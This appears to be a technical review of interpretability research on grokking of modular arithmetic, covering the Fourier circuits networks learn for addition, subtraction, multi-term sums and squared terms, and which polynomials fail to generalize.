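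Furuta and colleagues considered two technical objections. The first is that the starting weights were unlucky, which is an unlikely explanation because the results varied little across three seeds. The second is that freezing itself can cause failures. A frozen body works only with vectors that point in the directions it learned to use, so a new embedding must be trained to produce vectors in those directions. Using the same seed for both networks reduces this problem, but the failure on subtraction itself suggests that some of it remains.

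A change of sign would also make some of these failures likely, even if the waves were identical (derivation). Suppose a body passes on only the difference f(a) − f(b), where f is whatever the new embedding supplies. When a = b, the difference is zero, so the network gives every such pair the same answer. That is right for subtraction but wrong for addition, where a + a changes with a, and for multiplication. A body that passes on only the sum f(a) + f(b) cannot subtract, because it gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer.

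Real bodies are less rigid than this. For example, a network with a frozen addition body learned 2a − b from 30% of the pairs, even though input order matters there too. So the sign can explain why transfer between addition and subtraction is difficult, but not why it failed completely.

The results for the two operations match what we would expect from Park and colleagues' formula. The embedding, which the operations should share, transfers well, but the body, which contains the minus sign, does not.

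Joint training also points to a shared mechanism. Furuta and colleagues trained one network on addition, subtraction and multiplication together, so it could distinguish addition from subtraction only by the operation symbol. Its scores for these two operations showed the same Fourier pattern. The researchers took this to mean that both can use the same representation, even though separate training leads to different networks.

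### Data and training time

In transformers, subtraction seems to need somewhat more training data than addition. Power and colleagues found that symmetric operations, such as a + b, tended to generalize from a smaller fraction of the data than closely related asymmetric ones, such as a − b. They suggested that this may depend on the architecture, since a transformer can easily learn a symmetric operation by ignoring the positions of a and b.

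A network whose output doesn't depend on the order of its inputs can answer some held-out pairs from memory (derivation). Once it has memorized 5 + 2, it also answers 2 + 5 correctly. If 30% of all pairs are in the training set, then about 30% of the held-out pairs with a ≠ b have their reversed pair in it. Park and colleagues used this symmetry by adding the reversed pairs to the training set, which made networks grok symmetric operations sooner.

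Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, identify a corresponding symmetry in subtraction:

x − (−y) = y − (−x).

Modulo 7, for instance, 6 − 2 and 5 − 1 both equal 4, and the second pair is the negatives of the first in reverse order. This symmetry is harder to use because the inputs are arbitrary symbols, so the network first has to learn that 5 is the negative of 2 and 1 is the negative of 6 (derivation). Hwang and Park argue that networks generalize when they learn the symmetries of their task. Across 20 runs per task, networks whose predictions on symmetric inputs agreed closely enough reliably reached perfect accuracy. If they are right, subtraction could need more data or time than addition while using the same waves.

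The measured differences are modest. Furuta's networks grokked both operations from 30% of the pairs, the smallest fraction in the team's comparison. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers with position vectors on half of the pairs modulo 97. On average over three seeds, they first reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs after these numbers of steps:

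| Operation | Steps |
|---|---|
| Addition | about 2,900 |
| Subtraction | about 3,400 |
| Multiplication | about 2,600 |

Subtraction took about 500 steps (17%) longer than addition. But addition and multiplication, the two symmetric tasks, also differed by 300 steps, even though multiplication modulo 97 is almost the same problem as addition modulo 96. With only three seeds, the gap between addition and subtraction is weak evidence of any difference in difficulty (derivation).

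The addition and subtraction circuits also look similar in how concentrated they are. *Grokking Can Be Steered* gives each trained network a participation score, which is lower when its circuit is more concentrated. With p = 31 and 60% of the pairs used for training, the average score was 0.60 for addition and 0.59 for subtraction, compared with 0.43 for multiplication. The addition and subtraction networks were also almost equally robust to random deletions, scoring 0.67 and 0.68.

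One contrary result comes from Xu's *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, where the main weight updates for subtraction involved about three frequencies, compared with one for addition. But the subtraction updates were no more concentrated than the background updates, which Xu counts as a negative result.

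## How do networks add more than two terms?

The addition mechanism extends to longer sums because one rotation around a circle can follow another. But a perceptron whose activation is a power, such as x², needs exponentially more neurons as the number of terms grows. Other activations and deeper networks avoid this exponential growth. Perceptrons with a sine activation can learn from short sums and then add much longer ones. Transformers can now add dozens of terms, but they learned to do so only after researchers changed the training examples or targets.

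### Weights for any number of terms

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* extends Gromov's weights to c₁n₁ + … + c_S n_S modulo a prime p, where n₁, …, n_S are the inputs and c₁, …, c_S are fixed nonzero coefficients. The activation is σ(x) = x^S. Each neuron has one frequency k and S random phases. With ω = 2πk/p, its weights for input s and for candidate answer m are

U_s(n) = A cos(ωc_s n + φ_s) and W(m) = A cos(ωm + φ₁ + … + φ_S).

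With N neurons, the constant A = (2^S/(N·S!))^(1/(S+1)) makes the right answer score about 1. It does not affect which answer scores highest, so the steps below omit it. In these steps, α_s is the angle ωc_s n_s + φ_s.

1. The neuron raises cos α₁ + … + cos α_S to the power S. In the expansion, the product cos α₁ · … · cos α_S appears S! times, once for each order of its factors.
2. Multiplying two cosines gives half the cosine of the sum of their angles plus half the cosine of the difference. Multiplying all S cosines therefore gives 2^(S−1) waves, each with strength 1/2^(S−1). One of them is cos(α₁ + … + α_S).
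3. The output weight splits each wave in two and halves its strength again. The wave in c₁n₁ + … + c_S n_S − m comes out with no leftover phase and with strength S!/2^S.

For S = 2 the strength is 1/2, as in Gromov's construction. For S = 3, call the angles α, β and γ. The cube contains 6 cos α cos β cos γ, which equals

(3/2) · [cos(α+β+γ) + cos(α+β−γ) + cos(α−β+γ) + cos(α−β−γ)].

The output weight halves 3/2 to 3/4, which is 3!/2³. The cube also contains squares and cubes of single cosines, and these produce more waves. The table counts all the waves after multiplication by the output weight (derivation):

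| Input angles in the wave | Number of waves | Strength of each |
|---|---|---|
| α ± β ± γ | 8 | 3/4 |
| 2α ± β, and the same for other pairs | 24 | 3/8 |
| α, β or γ alone | 6 | 15/8 |
| 3α, 3β or 3γ | 6 | 1/8 |

Two terms gave nine waves and three terms give 44. Only one of the 44 has no leftover phase.

### Why the width grows exponentially

The sign patterns alone produce 2^S equally strong waves, and all but the wanted one are noise. As with two terms, the signal-to-noise ratio grows like √N, but each extra term lowers it sharply.

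Based on the strengths of the waves, the network needs about 6.3 times as many neurons for three terms as for two, and another 6.5 times as many for four, to keep the same ratio of signal to noise (derivation). Swaroop measured 96% accuracy with 64 neurons for two terms modulo 97, so similar accuracy should take roughly 400 neurons for three terms and 2,600 for four. With three terms, about three quarters of the noise (measured by squared strength) comes from the twelve waves that depend on only one input, even though they are not the most numerous.

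*Grokking Modular Polynomials* tested the constructed weights modulo 23 and found the same kind of exponential growth in the width they need.

Choosing the phases or signs carefully cancels the noise exactly, but the cost is still exponential. For three numbers,

24xyz = (x+y+z)³ − (x+y−z)³ − (x−y+z)³ − (−x+y+z)³.

Four cubing neurons can therefore produce the product xyz exactly. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) use the general form of this identity to show that (S+1) · 2^(S−1) · (p−1)/2 neurons are enough to add S terms modulo an odd prime p. That is 920 neurons for four terms modulo 47, but 12.8 million for 16 terms (derivation). They also prove that the exponential factor cannot be improved in general. In their 2,205 training runs, the width networks needed to fit the task almost perfectly grew in line with this count, though somewhat narrower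 networks often found good partial solutions.

### What trained perceptrons and transformers learn

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* trained a perceptron with 5,000 hidden neurons to add four terms modulo 11, using half of the 14,641 possible inputs, and the network grokked. The average inverse participation ratio rose throughout training, and the final network contained clearly periodic neurons, like the constructed network. As with multiplication, these results do not test the phases.

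Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, give a theoretical reason to expect both the single frequencies and the phase condition. They study the same kind of perceptron with a training objective that combines the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how little probability the network gives to the right answers, with a small penalty on the size of the weights. They compute this size by raising the Euclidean length of each neuron's full list of weights to the power S + 1, adding up the results and taking the (S+1)th root.

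The margin of a network is the smallest lead of the right answer over the best wrong answer, across all inputs. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the networks that minimize the objective approach the largest margin possible for weights of a given size. Li and colleagues could therefore study the largest-margin networks without following the training process. They proved that with at least 2^(2S−2) · (p−1) neurons, these networks have three properties:

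- Every neuron uses a single frequency, with cosine weights for each input and for the answer.
- The phases of its input weights add up to the phase of its output weight.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p−1)/2 has at least one neuron.

The required number of neurons comes from expanding cos(ω(n₁ + … + n_S − m)) into 2^S products of cosines and sines. By the sign-flipping identity, each product takes 2^(S−1) neurons at each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies. Li and colleagues note that this number may be larger than necessary. For four terms modulo 47, it is 2,944, over three times the count from Marchetti and colleagues.

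The theorem describes the best possible weights but does not prove that training reaches them. Li and colleagues therefore trained a perceptron with 2,944 neurons on half of all inputs for that task. After training, almost every neuron had its strength concentrated at one frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly over all 23 frequencies. Perceptrons that added three or five terms gave similar results.

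They also trained a one-layer transformer with 160 attention heads to add four terms modulo 31. For each head, they examined the matrix that determines how strongly one residue attends to another. These matrices contained waves along both rows and columns. This shows that attention is periodic in the residues, but it doesn't show how the transformer then combines the four numbers.

In another experiment, two-layer transformers learned sums of two, three, four and five terms from half of all inputs. The grokking delay shrank as the number of terms grew. Li and colleagues suggest that longer sums are harder to memorize, so a network has to learn useful features before it can fit the training examples.

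That explanation is plausible, but as the team added terms, it also lowered the modulus from 97 to 31, 11 and then 5 to keep the datasets similar in size. The number of available frequencies therefore fell from 48 to 2, and the number of possible inputs still varied from 29,791 for three terms to 3,125 for five (derivation). Any of these changes could have affected the delay.

### Coefficients and shared embeddings

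In the constructed weights, a coefficient multiplies the frequency of its input. To compute 2a + 3b with a wave of frequency k in the answer, the network needs a wave of frequency 2k in a and one of frequency 3k in b. For example, modulo 97, if the answer's wave has frequency 10, the input waves have frequency 20 in a and 30 in b.

A perceptron with separate weights for each input can learn these waves directly. Renaming a as 2a and b as 3b turns the task into ordinary addition, so the perceptron should need no more data than it does for addition (derivation).

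A transformer with one embedding for both positions must store both waves for every number, then use one from a and the other from b (derivation). It may therefore need up to twice as many frequencies in its embedding as in its answer. Answer frequencies can sometimes share an input frequency. For example, answer frequency 2 needs input frequencies 4 and 6, and answer frequency 3 needs 6 and 9, so together they need only three.

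This could explain a result in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*. The table gives the smallest training fraction from which its transformers grokked each expression modulo 97, when they started from random weights:

| Expression | Smallest training fraction |
|---|---|
| a + b | 30% |
| 2a − b | 40% |
| 2a + 3b | 40% |
| 2a − 3b | 40% |
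| 2a + b | 50% |

The need for extra waves is consistent with the gap between addition and the other four expressions (derivation). Sensitivity to input order is a less likely cause, because subtraction also depends on order and grokked from 30%. Subtraction needs only one frequency in the embedding for each frequency in the answer, because changing the sign of b doesn't change its frequency.

The expression 2a + b needed more data than 2a + 3b, but extra waves do not explain this, since both need two input waves for each answer wave. The difference may be noise, because the team tested fractions of the pairs in steps of ten percentage points with three random seeds. Networks given frozen embeddings from addition learned all four expressions from 30% of the pairs, which also suggests that finding suitable waves is part of the difficulty.

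### Avoiding exponential width

The exponential growth comes from using powers to multiply cosines. A sine activation avoids this: Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, proved that two hidden neurons are then enough for any number of terms. If each residue n has the weight ωn in both neurons, the first layer adds the angles before the activation (derivation). One neuron then outputs the sine of ω times the whole sum, and the other adds a quarter turn before the activation and outputs the cosine. The output weights combine them into cos(ω(n₁ + … + n_S − m)), as in the addition mechanism.

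ReLU networks do not need exponential width either. For a fixed number of terms, S, a width of S(p−1) + 1 neurons is enough (derivation), which is 185 neurons for four terms modulo 47. Each neuron receives the ordinary sum, before any remainder is taken, and starts to respond at a different whole number. Combining these neurons can give every possible sum its own scores. Huang and Li proved that the width must grow at least in proportion to S once S is large compared with p.

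However, a ReLU network of this kind works for only one length. Without a bias (a constant added to a neuron's input), no ReLU network can be correct for two lengths that leave different remainders modulo p. For example, modulo 7, going from three 1s to five 1s changes the right answer from 3 to 5. But it multiplies the total input, and therefore every score, by 5/3, so the same answer still has the highest score (derivation).

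Huang and Li trained both kinds of perceptron on sums of 2 to 19 terms and tested them on sums of up to 811. With enough training data, the sine networks stayed almost perfectly accurate on sums far longer than those in training, while the ReLU networks fell to chance accuracy.

Depth can also reduce the width a network needs. Marchetti and colleagues constructed recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step, that add one term at a time with a fixed width. They also constructed deep perceptrons that add neighbouring pairs of terms, then pairs of the results, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 128 terms. These constructions do not show that training finds such solutions, although the trained recurrent networks the team examined had partly similar weights.

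### Training networks to add up to 128 terms

Cryptography is a practical reason to study long sums. Several new encryption standards are based on Learning With Errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from many weighted sums of its entries modulo q, each with a small error added. If the secret contains only zeros and ones, each weighted sum is the sum modulo q of an unknown subset of the known weights.

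With this application in mind, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024), in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, trained four-layer transformers to add up to 128 terms modulo numbers as large as 974,269. The best earlier result they list is six terms. They made three changes:

- Each residue t enters the network as the point (cos(2πt/q), sin(2πt/q)), and the network outputs a point too. The network therefore starts with a wave that others have to learn.
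- Many training examples contain extra zeros, so that fewer terms vary. The test examples are ordinary random sums.
- An extra term in the loss stops the network from settling on the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every answer.

The extra zeros mattered most. With them, 99.8% of answers for 16 terms modulo 257 were off by at most 0.5% of the modulus. Without them, only 1.2% were that close, about the 1% expected from guessing (derivation). For 128 terms modulo 974,269, the transformers reached 93.3%, but the same tolerance there allows errors of up to 4,871, so this is approximate addition.

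The networks improved gradually, without grokking, and never overfitted. They trained on 10 million distinct examples, a tiny fraction of the roughly 4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs for 16 terms modulo 257.

Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, kept the inputs random and changed the targets. For a share of the training examples, usually 10% to 40%, the network has to give the sum modulo Kq instead of q, with K between 4 and 9. On 128 terms modulo 974,269, one million examples were enough for 97.0% of answers to fall within 5% of q. In the team's tests, the method with extra zeros reached 9.5% with the same amount of data, which is no better than guessing, and 93.9% with ten times as much. (The abstract gives these figures for 64 terms and smaller datasets, but the results table lists them as here.)

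The comparison may exaggerate the advantage. Saxena and colleagues had reported 93.3% accuracy to within 0.5% of q, a tolerance ten times as strict, on the same task with 10 million examples. Kikuchi and colleagues found that the older method is sensitive to details of the network, which might explain why it did worse in their experiments.

They also measured exact answers, after training on one million examples:

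| Input to the network | Terms | Modulus | Exact answers: larger modulus Kq | Exact answers: extra zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a circle | 64 | 97 | 97.4% | 58.7% |
| Points on a circle | 64 | 433 | 53.8% | 11.4% |
| Learned embedding | 32 | 31 | 96.5% | 38.7% |
| Learned embedding | 32 | 257 | 12.6% | 0.3% |

The rows with learned embeddings are closest to the networks in earlier sections, which also had to find their own waves.

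Kikuchi and colleagues think both methods help because sums pass the modulus fewer times during training. But Saxena and colleagues also tried replacing the extra zeros with a fixed nonzero number and got almost the same accuracy, which counts against this explanation. Modulo 257, the number was 160, which is larger than the average residue, so these sums would have passed the modulus more often than random ones.

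A better explanation may be that both methods reward partial progress (derivation). In an ordinary sum of 16 random residues, knowing 15 of them doesn't narrow down the answer, because the last one makes every answer equally likely. A network that handles 15 terms correctly therefore does no better than one that guesses. If most terms are fixed, the network can first learn sums in which only one or two vary. Saxena and colleagues indeed saw accuracy rise first on examples with few nonzero terms. The larger modulus also makes partial progress useful, because with K = 5, knowing all but one term rules out four fifths of the possible answers.

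The cryptographic results are still far from a practical attack. Saxena and colleagues left out the errors that make LWE hard and recovered secrets with six ones among 64 entries in 15% to 20% of attempts. Earlier attacks of this kind had recovered secrets with about three ones. Only about 75 million 64-entry secrets have six ones, so an ordinary program could try them all (derivation).

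## Does x² + y² resist grokking, and what is learned on it?

Computing x² + y² means squaring each input separately and then adding, so a network that squares the inputs first should be able to reuse the mechanism for addition. Gromov wrote down weights that do this, and every kind of network discussed below generalizes on the task. Doubt arose because Xu looked for a simple pattern of waves in a transformer that had learned x² + y² and did not find one. That result concerns how to describe the solution and does not mean that the task is hard to learn.

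### Networks generalize on x² + y²

Power and colleagues included x² + y² modulo 97 among the first grokking tasks. Symmetric operations like this one tended to need less data. They reported failure on a different polynomial, x³ + xy² + y, where their networks did not generalize even when trained on 95% of the pairs.

Gromov's perceptron reached 100% accuracy on x² + y². The paper gives no separate settings for this task, but its main experiments used p = 97 and trained on about half of the pairs. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, one-layer transformers trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 97 grokked a² + b², a² − b² and every other sum aⁿ + bⁿ up to the seventh power. Xu's two-layer transformers, trained on half of the pairs modulo 97, reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs for x² + y² after about 1,900 steps, sooner than for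 addition, subtraction or multiplication.

Mallinar and colleagues' kernel machine also learned x² + y² modulo 61 when they trained it on x + y at the same time, using 80% of the pairs.

### Repeated squares make the task easier

Xu's transformers may have learned x² + y² sooner than addition because its table repeats itself (derivation). The residues n and −n have the same square, so the 97 residues modulo 97 have only 49 different squares, including 0. The pairs (a, b), (−a, b), (a, −b) and (−a, −b) all have the same answer. If the training set contains 30% of all pairs, it includes at least one of these four with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. With half of all pairs, the probability is 94%.

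The network still has to discover which symbols are equivalent. This is fairly easy when the training set contains half of the table, because n and −n both appear with the same partner about 24 times, and the two answers match each time.

Other powers repeat more or less often, depending on the common factors of the exponent and p − 1 = 96 (derivation):

| Power | Different values, including 0 | Inputs sharing each nonzero value | Typical answers that 30% of the pairs include |
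|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 33 | 3 | 96% |
| 4 | 25 | 4 | 99.7% |
| 5 | 97 | 1 | 30% |
| 6 | 17 | 6 | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 97 | 1 | 30% |

Fifth and seventh powers only rearrange the residues modulo 97, so learning a⁵ + b⁵ is the same problem as learning a + b with the input symbols renamed. This holds even for a transformer with a shared embedding, because both inputs get the same new names. The other sums of powers give the network more repetition than addition does. Transformers grok addition from 30% of the pairs, so it is not surprising that they grok all of these sums too.

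The repetition also makes high accuracy weaker evidence of an algorithm (derivation). A network could treat n and −n as the same symbol, ignore the order of its inputs, and memorize everything else. Most pairs would then have seven equivalents. If it trained on half of the table, it could answer about 99% of the held-out pairs from memory, without any waves. Xu stopped training when held-out accuracy reached 98% in three consecutive evaluations, so a network that memorized in this way could have met this criterion. If it trained on 30% of the pairs, it would reach only about 91%. Furuta and colleagues did not count 92% as grokking on another polynomial, so their transformers probably learned more than these symmetries.

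### Gromov's weights for a sum of squares

For x² + y², Gromov's construction keeps the output weights for addition and squares each input inside the first-layer cosines:

U(a) = cos(ωa² + φ₁), V(b) = cos(ωb² + φ₂), W(c) = cos(ωc + φ₁ + φ₂),

where ω = 2πk/p and the phases are random for each neuron, as before. The proof for addition then applies with a² and b² in place of a and b.

For example, when p = 7, the squares of the inputs 3 and 4 are 9 and 16, which both leave remainder 2 when divided by 7. Both inputs therefore get the weights that an adding network gives to 2, and the network outputs 2 + 2 = 4. This is correct because 9 + 16 = 25, which leaves remainder 4.

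Squaring needs no extra neurons, because a perceptron with one-hot inputs stores a separate weight for every residue and can give x the weight that an adding network gives x². With random phases, the constructed adding network is equally likely to add any pair of residues correctly, so its expected accuracy is the same on sums of squares as on ordinary sums at every width (derivation). Modulo 97, 64 neurons should again get about 96% of the answers right.

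Gromov plotted neuron activity in a trained perceptron next to activity in the constructed one, and both networks reached 100% accuracy. This supports the claim that training finds similar weights, but Gromov did not report the phases or the inverse participation ratio for x² + y².

### What the embedding should look like

An ordinary Fourier analysis orders the inputs by n rather than n². Analyzed this way, the embedding in Gromov's weights should contain only cosines, because its waves take the same value at n and −n (derivation). These cosines should be spread over all frequencies, much as Gauss sums spread the waves of multiplication.

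To see why, take a wave of frequency k in n² and measure its strength at the ordinary frequency m. The combined angle depends on kn² + mn. Completing the square modulo p gives

kn² + mn = k(n + s)² − ks², with s = m/(2k).

Adding s to every n only reorders the residues, and the term −ks² only rotates the total. The sum over all n therefore has size √p at every frequency m.

For odd powers, (−n)ʳ = −nʳ, so the cosine wave contributes only ordinary cosines and the sine wave contributes only ordinary sines. The table compares the two cases modulo 7, for an embedding that stores the cosine and sine of the transformed input with equal strength in perpendicular directions. It uses frequency k = 1 and lists the sizes at ordinary frequencies 1, 2 and 3 (derivation):

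| Transformed input | Ordinary cosines | Ordinary sines |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 2.65, 2.65, 2.65 | 0, 0, 0 |
| n⁵ | 2.58, 2.07, 1.15 | 0.47, 3.43, 0.54 |

The neuron-logit map should differ from the embedding, because the outputs are still ordinary waves in c. If the network uses only a few key frequencies, this map should be sparse, as it is for addition.

Furuta and colleagues found that the embedding for a² + b² was spread over the frequencies, with a preference for cosines, while the neuron-logit map was sparse. They described the network as a superposition of multiplication and addition because its embedding resembled the one for multiplication and its neuron-logit map resembled the one for addition. However, a network that squares the inputs and then adds them would be expected to have the same spectra, so the spectra are not evidence that the network multiplies a by b.

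The task a² − b is a further check. A shared embedding must contain waves in n² for the first input and in n for the second, so it should have a few peaks on top of a spread of cosines (derivation). Furuta and colleagues indeed report an embedding that is both sparse and biased toward cosines, with a sparse neuron-logit map.

They also found that during training, the Fourier Coefficient Ratio, which compares cosines with sines, fell more for even powers, while the Fourier Frequency Density, which counts strong coefficients, fell more for odd powers.

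The missing sines explain the first result directly. They may also explain the second (derivation). The density compares each sine only with the strongest sine. For even powers, the sines contain only noise of similar strength at every frequency, so nearly all of them pass the threshold. For odd powers, the sines carry a real and uneven signal, as in the row for n⁵, so many fall below it.

### Xu's search for waves in the weight updates

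In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu did not study the embedding or the output weights. Xu asked which inputs are most sensitive to the changes that training makes. The set-up was the same as for the two-layer transformers above, and the analysis had three steps:

1. Take 20 consecutive updates to the attention weights and find the few directions that account for most of the movement. Xu calls these directions the spectral edge.
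2. Move the trained network's attention weights slightly along one direction, by 0.5% of their total size. For every pair (a, b), record the squared length of the change in the network's internal vector after the last layer.
3. Group the pairs by a quantity such as a + b modulo 97, average the response in each group, and apply the Fourier transform. The concentration F is the share of the power at the strongest frequency.

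An even spectrum over the 48 frequencies would give F ≈ 0.021. Xu analyzed the four tasks on which the networks had grokked:

| Task | Pairs grouped by | Leading frequencies | Highest F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | a + b | 25 and 26 | 0.40 |
| Multiplication | log a + log b | 29 | 0.32 |
| Subtraction | a − b | 6, 16 and 32 | 0.19 |
| x² + y² | several quantities | none dominant | 0.10–0.15 |

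For addition, the three leading directions all favored nearly the same frequency, and they were more concentrated on average than the weaker directions (0.29 against 0.18). For multiplication, the three agreed on frequency 29 once Xu switched to logarithms. For x² + y², the leading directions were no more concentrated than the weaker ones in any of five bases:

- the answer, a² + b²
- the logarithm of the answer
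- log u + log v, where u = a + 22b and v = a − 22b
- log u − log v
- a and b separately, both in ordinary order and after squaring

The numbers u and v are factors of a² + b² modulo 97, because 22² = 484 equals −1 and so uv = a² − 484b² = a² + b². The task can therefore be written as a multiplication, and log u + log v is the logarithm of the answer. This makes the second and third bases the same, so Xu tested only four distinct bases (derivation).

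A network is unlikely to need this factorization (derivation). The factorization exists only if −1 is a square modulo p, which is true for 97 and 113 but not for 59, yet Furuta and colleagues saw broadly the same patterns for all three primes.

Grouping by the answer is the right basis for testing Gromov's weights, so the missing peak there is evidence against the simplest version of the mechanism. Xu also found that 97% of the power in the plane of log u and log v lay off the diagonal, so the response depended mostly on which pair produced an answer and very little on the answer itself.

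### Do cross terms show that the network combines addition and multiplication?

Xu suggests that the network may use the identity a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab, which combines an addition with a multiplication. To test this, Xu tried to predict the response from waves in a + b, from waves in the logarithms, and from cross terms, which are products of the two kinds of wave. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the response that each set explains:

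| Waves used for the prediction | Addition | Multiplication | x² + y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves in a + b | 0.17–0.29 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Waves in the logarithms | 0.02 | 0.11–0.26 | 0.02 |
| Both kinds | 0.18–0.31 | 0.12–0.27 | 0.03–0.04 |
| Both kinds and their cross terms | 0.29–0.40 | 0.23–0.37 | 0.15–0.16 |

For x² + y², cross terms raised R² about fourfold, from 0.04 to 0.16, which still leaves 84% of the variation unexplained. Xu takes the increase as support for the combination and writes that cross terms help specifically on this task. But in the table, cross terms added nearly as much for two tasks that need no combination: between 0.09 and 0.11 for addition and between 0.10 and 0.11 for multiplication, compared with about 0.12 for x² + y². The fourfold increase looks large only because the starting value was so small.

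The test also leaves out waves in a² + b², which matter most for Gromov's mechanism. Its additive features are waves in a + b. By the same kind of Gauss sum as above, all the waves in a + b together explain only about 1% of a pure wave in a² + b², no more than they would explain of random numbers (derivation). Xu measured exactly 0.01. We would therefore expect the low score if the network used waves in a² + b², but also if it used something unrelated.

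### Do the findings conflict?

Xu's results are consistent with Gromov's construction, which proves that suitable weights exist in a perceptron. They would conflict only with the further claim that trained transformers use the same mechanism. The best evidence for that claim is the match with the spectra of Furuta and colleagues, which come from one-layer transformers trained on less data.

Xu's networks could use waves in the squares without showing a peak. They might use many frequencies. Seven to ten equally strong ones would give a concentration of 0.10 to 0.15 (derivation), although the weaker directions scored about the same. The method might also miss such waves, since it found no clear signal for subtraction, where waves in a − b are almost certainly involved. The published spectra come from a single random seed, so another run could look different. When Xu trained one network on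 x² + y², addition and multiplication together, its response on x² + y² moved closer to the pattern for addition.

The leading update directions may also be a poor guide to what a trained network computes. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026) studied them on two other tasks, tracking the depth of nested parentheses and translating simple commands into actions. Before grokking, most of the movement along the leading direction came from the gradient, the part of the update that reduces the training error. At grokking, the gradient's share fell to 5.3% on the first task and 0.2% on the second, and the rest came from weight decay.

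On the parentheses task, moving the network along the main direction barely changed its output, but removing the two leading directions lowered accuracy by 58 percentage points on average. A direction can therefore be important even if a small movement along it has little effect. Xu writes that modular arithmetic is different because its leading directions keep their wave patterns after grokking, but cites only addition and multiplication. For x² + y², nobody has reported how much of the movement comes from weight decay.

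The peak could also be truly absent. Xu's networks could have learned the symmetries of the table and memorized the rest, leaving few waves to find. This seems less likely than a solution with waves, since similar transformers learn waves for addition, but the accuracy figures don't rule it out.

### Experiments that would decide

A first check, which needs no new training, is to test Xu's networks on the held-out pairs that have no equivalent pair in the training set, about 60 of the roughly 4,700 in each run (derivation). A network that relies on symmetries and memory would get nearly all of these wrong, while one that adds squares would get them right.

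The next step would be to check whether the embedding for x² + y² contains waves in the squares of the inputs, cos(2πkn²/p) and sin(2πkn²/p). *Grokking Modular Polynomials* took a similar approach to multiplication, putting the weights in logarithmic order before measuring how periodic they were. Nguyen argues that the basis must match the algebra of the task, but leaves polynomials to future work.

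Squares complicate this measurement because they fill only 49 of the 97 positions. A researcher could instead fit the waves for each k directly to the embedding. A pure wave at one frequency would show up at each other frequency with only about 1% of its power, so a few key frequencies would stand out (derivation). If the network used nearly all frequencies, the fit would be ambiguous, because there are more waves than distinct squares. The task a⁵ + b⁵ avoids the problem because fifth powers fill every position.

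To show that the network depends on these waves, a researcher would have to delete the part of the neurons' activity that matches cos(ω(a² + b²)) and sin(ω(a² + b²)) at the key frequencies, and compare the drop in accuracy with that from deleting random parts of the same size. If accuracy fell to chance only when the waves were deleted, and keeping the waves alone preserved it, the transformer would be adding squares as Gromov's weights do. If accuracy hardly changed, the network would have to be using another method, which would explain why Xu found no dominant frequency.

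## Which polynomials fail to generalize, and does a rule predict them?

Networks repeatedly fail on a few polynomials with terms that contain both inputs, such as a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab² + b. They memorize the training pairs but get many or most of the held-out pairs wrong. The best available rule is that networks generalize on additively separable tasks, whose answers have the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)). This rule fits nearly all the polynomials researchers have tried. However, it doesn't predict which tasks networks will fail on, and networks also generalize on at least one task that is not separable.

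### The record of failures

Four polynomials modulo 97 from the original grokking experiments now appear in most lists of failures. On a³ + ab² + b, Power and colleagues' transformers did not generalize within 100,000 training steps at any training fraction up to 95%. Gromov's perceptron also failed on it, never getting more than 1% of held-out pairs right when trained on 90% of the pairs. On a² + ab + b², the perceptron reached about 97% accuracy when trained on 73% of the pairs, and it needed more than 95% of them to reach 100%.

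*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* has the most detailed record. The table gives the best held-out accuracy of Furuta and colleagues' one-layer transformers, trained from random weights:

| Training fraction | a² + ab + b² | a² + ab + b² + a | a³ + ab | a³ + ab² + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| 40% | 47% | 8.2% | 9.4% | 7.8% |
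| 50% | 56% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| 60% | 65% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| 70% | 74% | 17% | 14% | 13% |
| 80% | groks | 42% | 16% | 15% |
| 90% | groks | 67% | groks | 18% |

Newer experiments gave similar results. Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, trained two-layer transformers on all 12 original tasks, using half the data, five random seeds and up to 50,000 passes. Only the four polynomials in the table failed to generalize. Xu tested two of them, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, and no run exceeded 78% accuracy.

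The failing networks also differ internally. Shehper and Vaswani estimated how many independent directions carry information to the output layer. Their figures correspond to about 15 to 30 directions out of 128 in networks that grokked, and about 30 to 50 in networks that did not (derivation).

Differences in how often each answer occurs do not explain the failures. Furuta and colleagues compared these frequencies and found no significant difference between tasks that grok and tasks that don't. Modulo 97, a² + ab + b² has exactly the same counts as ab and a² + b²: 193 pairs (a, b) give 0, and 96 pairs give each of the other residues (derivation).

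### Two proposed rules

Furuta and colleagues noticed that networks grok (a + b)² easily but not a² + ab + b². They proposed that networks can learn a polynomial with cross terms (products of both inputs) if it is factorizable. They call a polynomial factorizable if it is a power of a + b or a − b, or a combination of such powers, like (a + b)² + a + b. They list sums of powers, such as a² + b², as a separate easy class.

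*Grokking Modular Polynomials* proposed a broader rule, which covers both classes. A two-layer perceptron will reach 100% accuracy on held-out pairs if the answer has the form

h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)),

where g₁, g₂ and h can be any functions on the residues. The researchers conjecture that this also holds for transformers and other standard networks.

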